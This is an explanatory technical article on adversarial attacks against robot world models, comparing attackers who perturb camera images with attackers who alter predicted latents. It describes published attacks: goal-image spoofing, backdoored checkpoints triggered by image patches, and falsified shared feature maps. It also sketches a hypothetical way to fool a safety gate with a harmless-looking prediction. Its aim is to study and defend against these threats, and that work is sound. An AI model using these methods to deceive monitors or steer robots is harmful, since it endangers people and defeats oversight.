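# Adversarial attacks on learned world models: attackers who change the observation and attackers who change the predicted latents

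## What is a learned world model, and what relies on its predictions?

A learned world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. Robots use such models to compare actions before carrying them out. For example, a robot arm above a cup can predict how the scene would look if it closed the gripper and moved up, or if it moved up with the gripper open. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare models on this task in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*. They credit Ha and Schmidhuber with proposing the idea of a world model in 2018, though roboticists were training dynamics models on data well before that.

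Attackers can also target these predictions. A small, deliberate change to a camera image can make a neural network produce a wrong output, and a world model passes the error on to whatever uses its predictions. Research on these attacks considers one attacker who can change only the camera image and another who can change the prediction itself. The difference between them depends on where the robot's software computes the prediction and where that prediction is used next.

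### From camera frame to action

A camera delivers a frame, o (for observation), and an encoder, E, turns it into a latent state, a set of numbers much smaller than the set of pixels. The size of the latent state varies a good deal between models. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps one vector for every patch of a 224-by-224-pixel image. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses about 200 times fewer, which makes planning up to about 50 times faster.

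A predictor, W, takes the latent state together with a second input, c, and computes the latent states that should follow. In some systems c is an instruction in words, such as "put both moka pots on the stove"; in others it is a sequence of candidate actions. In one line:

z = W(E(o), c)

The notation comes from *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026), which uses c for the instruction only. The output z is the predicted latents, or imagined future, and normally covers several time steps. (Many papers also write z for the latent state of the current frame, which is E(o) in this notation.) Some predictors produce all the steps in a short stretch at once. Others, such as LeWorldModel, predict one step at a time and use each predicted state as input for the next, so errors accumulate as the horizon grows.

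A component called the consumer then uses z to make a decision. The robot moves, the scene changes, the camera captures a new frame, and the cycle repeats.

Training teaches the predictor to match the encoder's later output. For LeWorldModel, the main loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the actual next frame. Training on this loss alone could produce a useless encoder that maps every frame to the same vector, so Maes and colleagues add a second term that pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution. Neither term directly measures anything in the physical world. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters for safety: the latent state is a learned summary of past observations, and two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that determines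 which action is safe.

### Recurrent, joint-embedding and world-action models

Dreamer is the best-known recurrent design. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which carries a memory from step to step. The model predicts the current latent state from the memory alone, while an encoder computes it from the memory and the new frame. Training brings the two results closer, and the model can then keep predicting without frames. A separate network, the actor, learns its behavior from the resulting sequences of predicted states. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions from the current state "without lookahead planning", so predicted sequences influence its decisions only through what it learned in training.

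Joint-embedding predictive models, by contrast, typically compute futures while the robot is working. They predict the encoder's output for the next frame and never need to reconstruct the frame. DINO-WM takes a ready-made image encoder, DINOv2, and leaves its weights fixed; LeWorldModel trains encoder and predictor together. Both receive a picture of the goal, o_g, and search for actions whose predicted final state, z_H, lies close to the goal's latent state:

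cost = ‖z_H − E(o_g)‖²

The search usually uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, samples again around those, and repeats. It uses a distance between latent states as a proxy for progress on the task. If the prediction is wrong, even a good search can rank the actions wrongly.

World-action models (WAMs) couple prediction of the future with generation of actions, which is also how the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) delimits them. They grew partly out of vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map images and an instruction straight to movements. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, write the typical WAM as two steps, first a prediction and then an action conditioned on it. In the notation above, the second step is

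a = A(o, c, z)

where A is the part of the model that generates actions. The observation therefore reaches the action by two routes. On the direct path, A reads features of the current image; on the imagination path, it reads z, which W has computed from the same image.

Not every WAM uses the second route at run time. Fast-WAM is trained to predict video but skips that prediction during execution. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), Fast-WAM's controlled comparisons show that removing the video training reduces performance more than removing the run-time prediction. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) interprets the result the same way but calls the real-world evidence limited. The categories also overlap, since the joint-embedding model in *LeWAM* (2026) can either output actions directly or plan by using its own predictions to score sampled actions.

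Labels are thus a poor guide to what an attack on the predictions could affect. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) instead classifies by function, and includes a VLA policy if a predicted future influences action generation, policy learning, the selection among candidates, or execution. An attack on a finished robot requires something to read z while the robot is running, so influence during policy learning alone is not enough.

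### Four consumers, and which of them the world corrects

A *reactive policy* computes the robot's next movements and treats z, if it uses z at all, as one internal feature among several. *BadWAM* uses the term only for policies that make no prediction, while Chen and colleagues use it for any policy whose errors the real environment keeps correcting. A *model-predictive planner* computes a separate z for each candidate action sequence and picks the sequence with the best score. A *verifier* answers a question about an imagined future, such as whether it shows the requested task. A *safety gate* predicts success or collision from an imagined rollout, then allows or aborts the action. Chen and colleagues call a planner, verifier or gate an "oracle" when it treats z as a true account of the future.

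The policy's advantage is that it gets feedback from the real scene. For example, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LingBot-VA, a WAM built on a large video generator. LingBot-VA predicts four latent frames and generates the sixteen actions that go with them. The robot carries out the actions, the camera records the result, and the encoded camera frames go into the model's memory as the basis for the next prediction. A bad z can spoil those sixteen actions, but the next prediction starts from the current scene.

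In the same paper, this correction weakened when the developers, to save time, let the model predict the next stretch while the robot was still executing the last one. The model used its earlier predicted frames in place of real ones that had not yet arrived. It tended to continue its own predicted video and ignore the most recent real observation, and the robot's trajectory drifted. The developers fixed this by recomputing the stale frames from the latest real one before predicting further.

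A gate cannot use new observations to correct its judgment within a single decision, because no frame from the imagined future exists yet. A wrongly approved action can be detected only after the robot has moved, and a wrongful stop can't be detected at all because the predicted events never take place. A gate that reads z from the policy's own encoder also inherits the encoder's mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system under evaluation. *BadWAM* points out that a monitor that reads only z and the instruction also cannot tell whether the action about to be executed matches the imagined future.

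Chen and colleagues class the planner with the gate as consumers that get no corrective signal. That claim is too strong for most planners of this kind. LeWorldModel's planner, for example, executes only the first few actions of its plan and then plans again from a new observation. It gets no correction while it ranks candidate plans, but it does get one before the next ranking. For every consumer, feedback helps only as far as the new frame is accurate, and an attacker who alters every frame also alters the correction.

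### RynnVLA-002, LingBot-VA and LaDi-WM

Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on three published systems, chosen because imagination reaches the action differently in each.

| System | What it predicts | How the prediction reaches the action | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnVLA-002 | Image tokens from a fixed codebook | It does not | 94.4% |
| LingBot-VA | Continuous video latents | The action generator attends to them | 98.5% |
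| LaDi-WM | Continuous image features | The policy reads them to refine a first draft of the action | 90.7% |

*RynnVLA-002* (Cen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that outputs actions when given an instruction, the robot's joint state and recent images. The same network, with the same weights, also outputs the next image when given an image and an action, but it does not use generated images to compute actions. World-model training still improved the policy. In one comparison it raised average success in simulation from 91.6% to 94.6%, and it raised success on a real arm with a single target object from 30% to 80%, over ten trials per setting. RynnVLA-002 is therefore useful as a control, because its policy benefits from having learned to predict but a corrupted prediction cannot affect the robot's movements.

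LingBot-VA is designed to base its actions on its predictions. It first predicts the coming latent frames, then uses them, along with the history of real frames and past actions, to infer which actions would bring them about. Chen and colleagues nevertheless classify the coupling as weak at the task level, based on their experiments rather than the architecture. The way the action generator was trained may help explain this. To save computation, LingBot-VA stops denoising its predicted frames a little over halfway, so its developers trained the action generator to work with partly noisy frames. That training may well help it tolerate other damage to z. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) introduces a successor, LingBot-VA 2.0, whose video and action parts are trained from scratch, whereas the first version adapted an existing video generator.

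The reliance on predictions is clearest in *LaDi-WM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The policy drafts a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the image features that would follow, and the policy runs again with those predictions as an extra input. When the policy was trained on ten demonstrations per task, success on long tasks was 40.8% without predictions, 60.7% after one round of refinement and 68.7% after two, with no gain from further rounds. Success was only 40.2% when the policy received a copy of the current observation in place of the predicted future, so the gain came from the content of the predictions and not merely from the extra input. The policy also reads the current image features, which come from the same encoders as the predicted ones.

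As published, LaDi-WM refines one action sequence and does not rank several. Chen and colleagues added the ranking. Every five steps, their planner samples four candidates, scores the predicted result of each and picks the best. They call the combination a "native imagination-driven MPC" (model-predictive control), but only the refinement is native to LaDi-WM.

The success rates in the table come from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks that *LIBERO* (2023) introduced for research on robots that keep learning new tasks. Developers commonly report four suites of ten tasks each. Three vary spatial relations, objects and goals respectively; the fourth, LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. The usual measure is closed-loop success, the share of full episodes in which the robot completes its task while repeatedly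 observing and acting. The three teams counted episodes differently, so small gaps between the systems mean little. The figures do show that all three systems work well on the long tasks when they are not under attack.

### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that an attacker chooses to make a model's output wrong. If the change is δ, the model receives o + δ instead of the original input o. The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. Chen and colleagues and *BadWAM* both state it in the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets every pixel value change at once, but none by more than ε. How large a change a given ε allows depends on the pixel scale. A budget of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half that if they run from −1 to 1.

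A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. For WAMs, *BadWAM* separates black-box attackers who see only the actions from those who also see the imagined future.

Projected gradient descent, a common white-box method, computes how the attacker's objective changes with each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the direction that advances that objective. It then cuts the total change back to the budget and repeats both steps a set number of times. The method needs the quantity under attack to be differentiable with respect to the pixels. LingBot-VA's mapping from image to z is differentiable, but RynnVLA-002 turns images into discrete codebook entries, which interrupts the gradient.

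A threat model describes what an attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what counts as harm. An attacker targeting a robot with a world model may be able to change the observation o or, in what Chen and colleagues call the oracle threat model, the predicted latents z.

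## What can each attacker change, and is direct access to latents realistic?

An attacker who can change only the camera image picks a perturbation δ within the pixel budget, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The encoder and the predictor then run as usual on the altered image, and the consumer receives

z_obs = W(E(o + δ), c)

This is the observation-space attacker. The oracle attacker leaves the image alone, lets the encoder and predictor finish, and alters their result:

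z_orc = W(E(o), c) + η, with ‖η‖ ≤ ρ

Here η is the change to the predicted latents and ρ is the latent budget. In a world-action model that uses both routes from image to action, the observation-space attacker produces the action A(o + δ, c, z_obs), and the oracle attacker produces A(o, c, z_orc). The altered image enters the first expression both directly, as o + δ, and through z_obs, so the choice of attacker affects attribution.

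With a planner, each candidate action sequence has its own z. A single δ shifts all of these predictions together, but an oracle attacker with direct access could add a different η to each candidate, for example to make one bad plan look good. A threat model should state whether it allows this.

Chen and colleagues write equations only for the observation-space attacker. They name the latent-space attacker but give it no formula or budget. The nearest published definition comes from split computing, in which a small device runs the first layers of a neural network and a server runs the rest. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) defines an input attack and a latent attack, each with a norm bound. Zhang and colleagues note that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, whereas latent values are limited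 only by the computer's number format. Researchers first used norm bounds on images to model changes a person would not notice. Nobody looks at a latent vector, so Zhang and colleagues justify the latent bound as a worst-case test instead. The bound ρ therefore has no natural unit, and the same value may be negligible in one model and enormous in another.

Direct access to latents doesn't always make an attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at equal distortion, an attack on the latent does less damage than an attack on the input. They measure distortion as the information about the correct label that the input contains and the latent lacks. An altered image cannot contain more of this information than the original, so an equal loss leaves less of it in the latent when the input is attacked. They also tried both attacks on a small network that classified handwritten digits with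 99.4% accuracy. At a budget of 0.05, the input attack reduced accuracy to 78.6% and the latent attack to 88.6%. At 0.10, they reduced it to 1.2% and 20.6%. But the same budget does not produce the same distortion in the input and the latent, and an attacker who can write to latents has little reason to stop at 0.10.

The latents in that study encode the current input, so they correspond to E(o), not z. An attacker who adds η to E(o) gets W(E(o) + η, c), so the change still passes through the predictor. Much of the published evidence on latent write access is about encodings of the current scene and applies only partly to predicted latents.

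### Knowing, reading and writing

An attacker with white-box knowledge of a model does not necessarily have write access to it. Anyone who downloads an open robot model has this knowledge, but cannot use it to alter the copy on someone else's robot. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the encoder and the world model but may not modify the weights or interfere with the consumer. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for ARB4WM, an attack on Dreamer agents. Its objectives use the agent's internal latent states, but the attacker changes the image, not "an arbitrarily writable latent buffer".

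The gap between what the attacker knows and what it can change is especially wide in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026). The attacker supplies demonstration videos to a robot developer, who feeds them to a world model to generate more training data. The attacker has full gradient access to that world model. Rathbun and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that world models are so expensive to train that developers will probably use publicly known ones. Training Cosmos-Predict 2.5, for example, took 4,096 H100 GPUs. But the attacker can alter only the video frames, within a norm bound, and cannot control the prompts or reward functions that the developer uses later.

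Being able to read latents is separate from being able to change them. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct the original images from the intermediate features that a split network transmits, and reports that fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features are enough to train the method. An eavesdropper who uses it learns what the camera recorded but cannot change any decision. Read access can also support an attack that changes something other than the latents. BadWAM, for example, changes the image so that the robot's action goes wrong while the predicted future stays nearly the same, and it has to observe the predictions to do this.

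Existing classifications of attackers tend to mix these permissions. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, lists five profiles: white-box, grey-box, black-box, insider and supply-chain. The white-box profile includes both gradient-based changes to the encoder's input and poisoning of the dynamics model, although only poisoning requires permission to write to the model or its training data. None of the five isolates an attacker who writes to predicted latents at run time. Sorting by write permission makes the differences easier to see:

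| The attacker writes to | When | What changes | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image, o | While the robot runs | The prediction becomes W(E(o + δ), c) | Weights, goal image, consumer |
| Goal image, o_g | Before planning | The planner's cost becomes ‖z_H − E(o_g + δ)‖² | Camera image, weights, and the prediction for any given action sequence |
| Predicted latents, z | While the robot runs, after prediction and before use | The consumer receives z + η | Camera image, weights |
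| Weights of E and W | Before the user installs the model | A different encoder and predictor process every image | The user's controller, goals and data |
| Training data | Before training | Whatever the victim trains on the data | Training code, and all inputs at run time |

The goal-image attack gives the planner a false latent goal by changing an image, not by changing the latents directly. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, changed each pixel of the goal image by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps and gave the result to LeWorldModel's planner. They ran one block-moving episode twice with the same weights, search method and random seed. With the clean goal image, the block ended up at the true goal. With the altered image, it ended up next to a false position the attacker had chosen. Across 300 episodes, random noise twice as large as the attack's pixel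 changes did no harm. The attack doesn't change the world model's prediction for any given action sequence, so every prediction may be accurate while the robot moves the block to the wrong place.

### What "oracle" means

Chen and colleagues use "oracle" to mean a trusting consumer, which is the attacker's victim. The word has an older meaning in cryptography and in research on black-box attacks, where an oracle is a system that answers the attacker's queries and so serves as the attacker's tool. BadWAM uses the robot's model in this way, and according to Wang and colleagues it makes 17 queries by default each time the robot replans. In "oracle threat model", the word has a third meaning, the attacker's direct access to z.

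Chen and colleagues use that last phrase inconsistently. In most of their paper it refers to an image attack that they judge by its effect on a trusting consumer. Their table of attacker capabilities allows only a bounded change to the observation. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0, adds δ to the image at every step, and changes z only through the image. The meaning changes after their experiment with the LaDi-WM planner, where they find that an image attack cannot separate the robot's direct use of the image from its use of predictions. They conclude that the attacker must manipulate "the predicted latent directly", which their table does not allow, and they repeat this conclusion in the limitations section.

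This makes one of their results hard to interpret. For LingBot-VA, they report success under "oracle-attacked imagination" at a budget of 0.8 and under a "direct observation attack" at 1.5. The contrasting labels suggest that the first test changed z itself, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as direct corruption of future representations. However, the caption of the opening figure attributes the first result to a bounded perturbation that steers the prediction, and image attacks on LingBot-VA elsewhere in the paper also go up to 0.8. The paper never specifies a latent budget. An image attack optimized to disturb the prediction therefore seems more likely, but the wording is ambiguous.

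### Inside the robot's own software

An oracle attacker can exist outside the laboratory only if z is stored or sent somewhere an outsider can write to. When a single program computes both the prediction and the action, z exists briefly in that program's memory. An intruder who can overwrite this memory can usually overwrite the action too, which is much easier because sending a robot arm to the wrong place requires no gradients or knowledge of the latent space.

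A recent security flaw in LeRobot fits this pattern. LeRobot is an open-source library for robot learning that can run a policy on a server and send its actions to the robot. *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that versions through 0.5.1 let anyone who could reach the server or the robot over the network run code on it without logging in. The vulnerable calls between server and robot carry instructions, observations and actions, so predicted latents need not cross the network. An intruder running code on the server could probably find z in memory, but would already control the actions the server returns.

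Robots that divide their software among several programs give attackers more places to interfere. Many use ROS 2, a framework in which programs exchange messages such as camera frames, detected objects and motor commands. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) used a tampered software package to steal a small autonomous car's security credentials, then joined its network as a trusted participant. They sent false detections that made the car brake for no reason or drive past real stop signs. These detections resemble latents in one respect, because the control program acts on them without checking the image. But the researchers could also use the stolen credentials to send false motor commands, which made the car brake, accelerate or turn in circles.

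Sakib and colleagues had both kinds of access because they had stolen all the credentials. The security layer of ROS 2 can give each program its own identity and permissions. With permissions set this way, an attacker who stole only the credentials of a program that publishes predictions could send false predictions but not false commands. Sakib and colleagues did not test this narrower theft, which would require a robot whose world model runs as a separate program.

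Some robots store a latent in memory that one process writes and another reads. Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, runs two networks on separate onboard processors. A large vision-language model updates a "shared memory latent vector" seven to nine times a second, and a smaller network reads it while computing movements 200 times a second. A false value could therefore affect more than 20 control steps before the next update replaced it. The vector encodes what the robot should do, not what will happen, so altering it would not be an attack on a predicted future. A world-action model with the same layout would keep z in shared memory too, but an attacker would still need to run code on the robot to change it.

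### Features and predictions sent over a network

Large models often need more computing power than a robot carries. *RoboECC* (2026) reports that real-time control requires more than 30 actions a second, while unoptimized VLA policies typically produce 3 to 5. It calls dividing the work between robot and cloud the primary solution, but SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes the field as split. Helix runs entirely on board, while DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world-action model from NVIDIA, needs two GPUs away from the robot.

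What an attacker on the network can change depends on where the developer splits the system. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which camera images go to a model in the cloud and actions come back. If that model predicts a future, z stays inside the server. An attacker on the link could change the images, which is an ordinary observation-space attack, or change the returning actions directly, without needing to alter the predictions. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system that runs the main part of the model in the cloud and a decoder on the robot that turns its output into actions. Intermediate output therefore crosses the network, but Gemini Robotics is a VLA policy, so that output need not contain a predicted future.

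Zhang, Abdi and colleagues study an attack on split computing in which an attacker between the device and the server intercepts the features and alters them without detection. They tested ten attack methods on six network architectures, using a standard image-classification dataset. Such tests assume that the interception succeeds and measure the resulting damage. Standard message authentication would let the server detect the alteration, unless the attacker also had the keys.

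The robot planner in *ForeAct* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing design to a predicted future that an attacker could write to. A remote server receives the robot's camera image and generates a picture of how the scene should look partway through the next subtask. It sends the picture and a short text description of the subtask to a VLA policy on the robot's own computer. The policy reads both, along with the current views from three cameras. Someone who altered the returned picture would change the predicted future without changing the cameras, the weights or the policy. The oracle attacker in the threat model does the same, except that it alters latents rather than a decoded image.

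The policy seems to use the picture. Across 11 real-world tasks, average success was 87.4% with the picture and the text, and 57.1% for the same type of policy with text guidance alone. A false picture could well misdirect the robot, though the ForeAct experiments include no attack. An attacker with access to the link could more easily change the text, which travels in the same packet, because writing a false instruction takes no optimization.

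### Feature maps shared between vehicles

The strongest evidence that outsiders can write to latents comes from collaborative perception, in which nearby vehicles share what they sense to see around obstacles. Vehicles may exchange raw sensor data, detections, or learned feature maps. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes exchanging feature maps as now the dominant approach. Each vehicle computes its own map and the others fuse it with theirs, so by design every participant can change part of its neighbors' latent input.

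An attacker in this setting would usually know the model as well. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) explains that manufacturers or service providers train the model centrally and install it in every vehicle, because the features would otherwise be incompatible. An attacker who compromises one vehicle therefore obtains the model's parameters and the feature maps that the vehicle receives. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) specifies an attacker who compromises k of n vehicles (1 ≤ k ≤ n − 1) and adds a bounded change to each of their feature maps to hide real objects or create false ones. The compromised vehicles may include the one whose perception is under attack. Such attacks are several years old. *GLST* (2026) credits Tu and colleagues with showing that a few malicious participants can cause severe detection errors, and describes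 newer attacks that make false features resemble ordinary ones.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao traced the consequences as far as the victim's driving. In simplified form, the victim computes

y′ = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X), …)

where f(V), f(A) and f(X) are the feature maps of the victim, the attacker and an honest third vehicle, and g fuses them and detects objects. The attacker has a valid identity and alters only its own message, so authenticating the channel does not help. Its changes shift the apparent position of a nearby car by no more than half a meter per frame. When the shifts continue in one direction, the victim's tracking and prediction software infers a lane change that is not happening. In closed-loop simulation, this caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. The opposite attack, which made a car that really was approaching appear to move away, increased collision risk in 40%.

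These attackers have less control than the oracle attacker. Honest vehicles detect the same car in its true position, and their features shift the fused result back toward it. In one example, inserting false features at normal strength left the detected car near its true position. Multiplying the false features by 1.5 moved the detected car to the intended position, but factors of 2.5 or more made it match that position less well. The attacker also has to finish each change within 50 milliseconds, without seeing the other vehicles' current features.

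The same experiments show why the choice of norm matters for ρ. The attack altered about 50 of some 140,000 locations in the feature map. This change would be tiny under a budget that averages over the whole map, but might be large under one that limits the largest single value.

Shared feature maps describe the present scene, and the victim then computes its own predictions. The attacker therefore changes part of E(o), which causes the false prediction. If vehicles or robots began to exchange predicted latents, a dishonest participant would become an oracle attacker for the part it contributed.

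### Backdoors in model checkpoints

Attackers who can supply the model need no access to the running robot's memory or network. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the weights of two world models, DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel. A backdoor stays inactive until a trigger appears, such as a red patch in the camera image. In the DreamerV3 attack, the tampered encoder maps any image with the trigger to a latent state the attacker chose. From that state, the tampered predictor forecasts a stable future for the attacker's preferred action and a bad one for every other action. A user who trains a new controller on this model teaches it the attacker's action, even if they use clean data and their own reward and never see the trigger. The LeWorldModel attack distorts the costs the planner uses to rank its candidates.

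With the strongest settings, the backdoor took over every step where the trigger was present. Success on clean tasks stayed at about 75% or higher, and the effect stopped once the trigger was gone.

A backdoor attack also makes the consumer act on false predictions, but nobody writes to z. The attacker loses access when the model is released and cannot adjust the prediction to the scene in front of the robot. Someone must also get the trigger into the camera image later, so the attack requires both write access to the weights and some influence over the observation. (Riaño and colleagues inserted their triggers digitally or in simulation and did not test printed ones.) An oracle attacker needs neither and leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

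A backdoor is a more plausible threat from an outside attacker than writing directly to z. Developers already download pretrained models, and Riaño and colleagues expect them to do so more as training costs rise. To write to z, an attacker must have access to the system while it is making a decision.

### Where the oracle attacker is plausible

The oracle attacker is plausible where predictions pass between programs, machines or owners, and the attacker can control those predictions but not the motor commands. Among existing designs, the return link in ForeAct comes closest to meeting these conditions, provided that the link lacks authentication or the attacker has compromised the server. A robot whose world-model program has separate permissions would be another case.

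A safety gate could make direct access to z valuable even to an attacker who already controls the actions. Suppose the gate runs on a protected computer and receives z from the robot's main computer. If an intruder on the main computer orders a dangerous movement, the gate blocks it. But if the intruder also sends the gate a harmless-looking z, the movement goes ahead, and the intruder doesn't need write access to the gate. This example is hypothetical, but the gate is the kind of consumer of z that Chen and colleagues worry about most.

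Where one program computes both z and the action, direct write access to z is better understood as a worst-case assumption. If a component that reads only z makes the same decision for every latent within ρ of the true prediction, no image attack that keeps z within that distance can change the decision. A decision that withstands all such image attacks may still change when an attacker edits z directly, because there may be no image the attacker could produce that causes the harmful latent change η.

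Direct access to latents is also useful as a diagnostic. Researchers can change any part of their own copy of a model, so they can alter z while keeping the image fixed. Chen and colleagues want the oracle threat model mainly as a diagnostic, and they don't describe how an outsider could gain such access to the systems they tested.

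## Which predicted futures can each attacker produce?

An attacker who changes the camera image can produce only the predictions that some permitted image leads to. These predictions form the reachable set:

R(ε) = { W(E(o + δ), c) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The oracle attacker can produce any latents within distance ρ of the true prediction z. These form a ball:

B(ρ) = { z + η : ‖η‖ ≤ ρ }

The ball extends equally far in every direction in the chosen norm, regardless of the encoder and predictor, but the shape of the reachable set depends on the network, which may respond strongly to some changes in the image and barely to others. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, studied such sets in image classifiers, where the set contains every final-layer output that a bounded change to the image can produce. They note that this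 set is not convex in a network with several layers. A point halfway between two reachable outputs may therefore be unreachable, which makes the set hard to search or describe exactly.

For models that generate predictions from random noise, the definition must also fix the noise, because otherwise z would vary even for the same image. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks eight world-action models, including LingBot-VA, and uses the same noise for the clean and the attacked prediction.

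### When the ball contains the reachable set

Suppose that the map from image to prediction has Lipschitz constant L on the permitted images. Then, for every permitted δ,

‖W(E(o + δ), c) − W(E(o), c)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖∞ ≤ Lε

No permitted image can move the prediction farther than Lε, so the reachable set lies inside the ball B(Lε). The image attacker therefore cannot change the decision of a consumer that reads only z, such as a safety gate, if that decision is the same throughout the ball. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step to certify the robustness of networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image.

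The guarantee requires a test radius ρ of at least Lε, and L depends on the norms used. Most methods for building networks with a known L measure changes by Euclidean length. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image by ε makes a change of Euclidean length 388ε, so the required ρ can be large even when the Euclidean L is modest.

Finding a useful L is the main difficulty. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a far too pessimistic one. Wong and Kolter found such bounds many orders of magnitude looser than those from their own method, which encloses the reachable set in a convex region. They used it to train a handwritten-digit classifier whose error provably stays below 5.8% under any attack up to ε = 0.1. Their method was built for networks with a simple piecewise-linear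 activation, but LeWorldModel and LingBot-VA are transformers. Attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so no single constant holds for all inputs. A finite L normally exists over the limited range of pixel values, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Attacks can give a lower bound on L. Bhosikar and colleagues moved LeWorldModel's encoding of an image by 6.4 units while changing each pixel by at most one of 255 brightness steps. L is therefore at least 6.4 per brightness step for such an image, even before the predictor runs, and a budget of four steps gives a ball with a radius of at least 25.6. The median distance between the encodings of two unrelated scenes is 19.7. A consumer that made the same decision throughout that ball would have to ignore most differences between scenes, so the guarantee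 is useless here. The reachable set may fill only a small part of the ball, so an attacker with four steps can't necessarily reach every unrelated scene.

### Why the converse fails

A consumer that changes its decision somewhere in the ball may still be safe from the image attacker. A small example makes this clear. Let the image have two values and the prediction two coordinates, with

z₁ = 2o₁ and z₂ = 0.1o₂

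At ε = 0.1, the image attacker can move z₁ by up to 0.2 and z₂ by up to 0.01. The largest stretch is 2, so L = 2 in the max norm and Lε = 0.2. Suppose the oracle attacker's budget is this same distance, ρ = 0.2, and the consumer changes its decision when z₂ moves by 0.05.

The oracle attacker can make that change with a quarter of its budget. The image attacker can make only a fifth of the change and would need ε = 0.5 to make all of it. The image attacker's reachable set is a 0.4 by 0.02 rectangle inside the oracle attacker's 0.4 by 0.4 square, and covers 5% of its area. Each additional coordinate that the network compresses as strongly as z₂ would divide that share by 20.

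With ρ = 0.1, neither set contains the other. The oracle attacker can still move z₂ by 0.05, but the image attacker can move z₁ twice as far as the oracle attacker. An oracle attack is therefore a worst case for a consumer of z only if ρ is large enough to cover the reachable set.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes the same one-way relation for malware, comparing attacks on a program's numerical features with attacks on the program itself. A disguised program can fool the classifier only if some permitted change to the features would fool it. Such a change is not sufficient, because the attacker must also find a working program with the altered features. The search is easier for images when gradients are available, but the attacker may still find no permitted image with the desired latents.

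### When the consumer also reads the image

The containment result applies to consumers that read only z. If the consumer also reads the image directly and δ changes the image, no choice of η lets the oracle attacker give the consumer the same inputs as the image attacker does, however large ρ is.

If the consumer in the example instead ignores z and changes its decision when o₂ moves by 0.05, the image attacker can now change the decision, although z₂ moves by only 0.005. The oracle attacker cannot, so neither attacker is stronger in general.

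Shared encoders commonly let one altered image affect several parts of an agent. In Dreamer-style agents, according to *ARB4WM* (2026), it can affect the current action, the recurrent memory, the value estimates and the imagined futures through the same pipeline.

An attacker may not need to move the predicted future far to make a robot fail. Dai and colleagues searched for a perturbation of at most 4/255 that would push the robot's action toward a chosen value while keeping the predicted future close to the clean one. On LIBERO, the attack moved FastWAM-Joint's predicted future by 0.53 of its length, less than the 0.65 caused by random noise of the same size. The robot succeeded in 75% to 98% of episodes with noise, depending on the suite, but in at most 1% with the attack. Restoring the clean future in the attacked model removed only 12% of the attack's effect on the action, while restoring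 the clean features of the current frame removed 99%. Two more models gave similar results, but in LingBot-VA most of the effect passed through the predicted future.

The evidence from *BadWAM* is weaker on this point. Li and colleagues penalized changes to the predicted future and still reduced one model's success on LIBERO from 98.1% to 63.0%. But in their comparison, the predicted future changed almost as much with the penalty (13.04 on average) as without it (14.01).

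### Corruption and steering in LingBot-VA

Chen and colleagues explored the reachable set of LingBot-VA with two kinds of search. Untargeted corruption looks for any prediction that points in a different direction from the clean one:

corruption = 1 − cos(z_obs, z)

Targeted steering looks for a prediction close to a chosen one, z_tgt:

gap closed = 1 − ‖z_obs − z_tgt‖ / ‖z − z_tgt‖

A value of 1 means that the prediction has reached the target, and 0 means that it is no closer than before.

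Corruption turned out to be easy. The following table gives averages over five tasks, with approximate angles calculated from the reported values.

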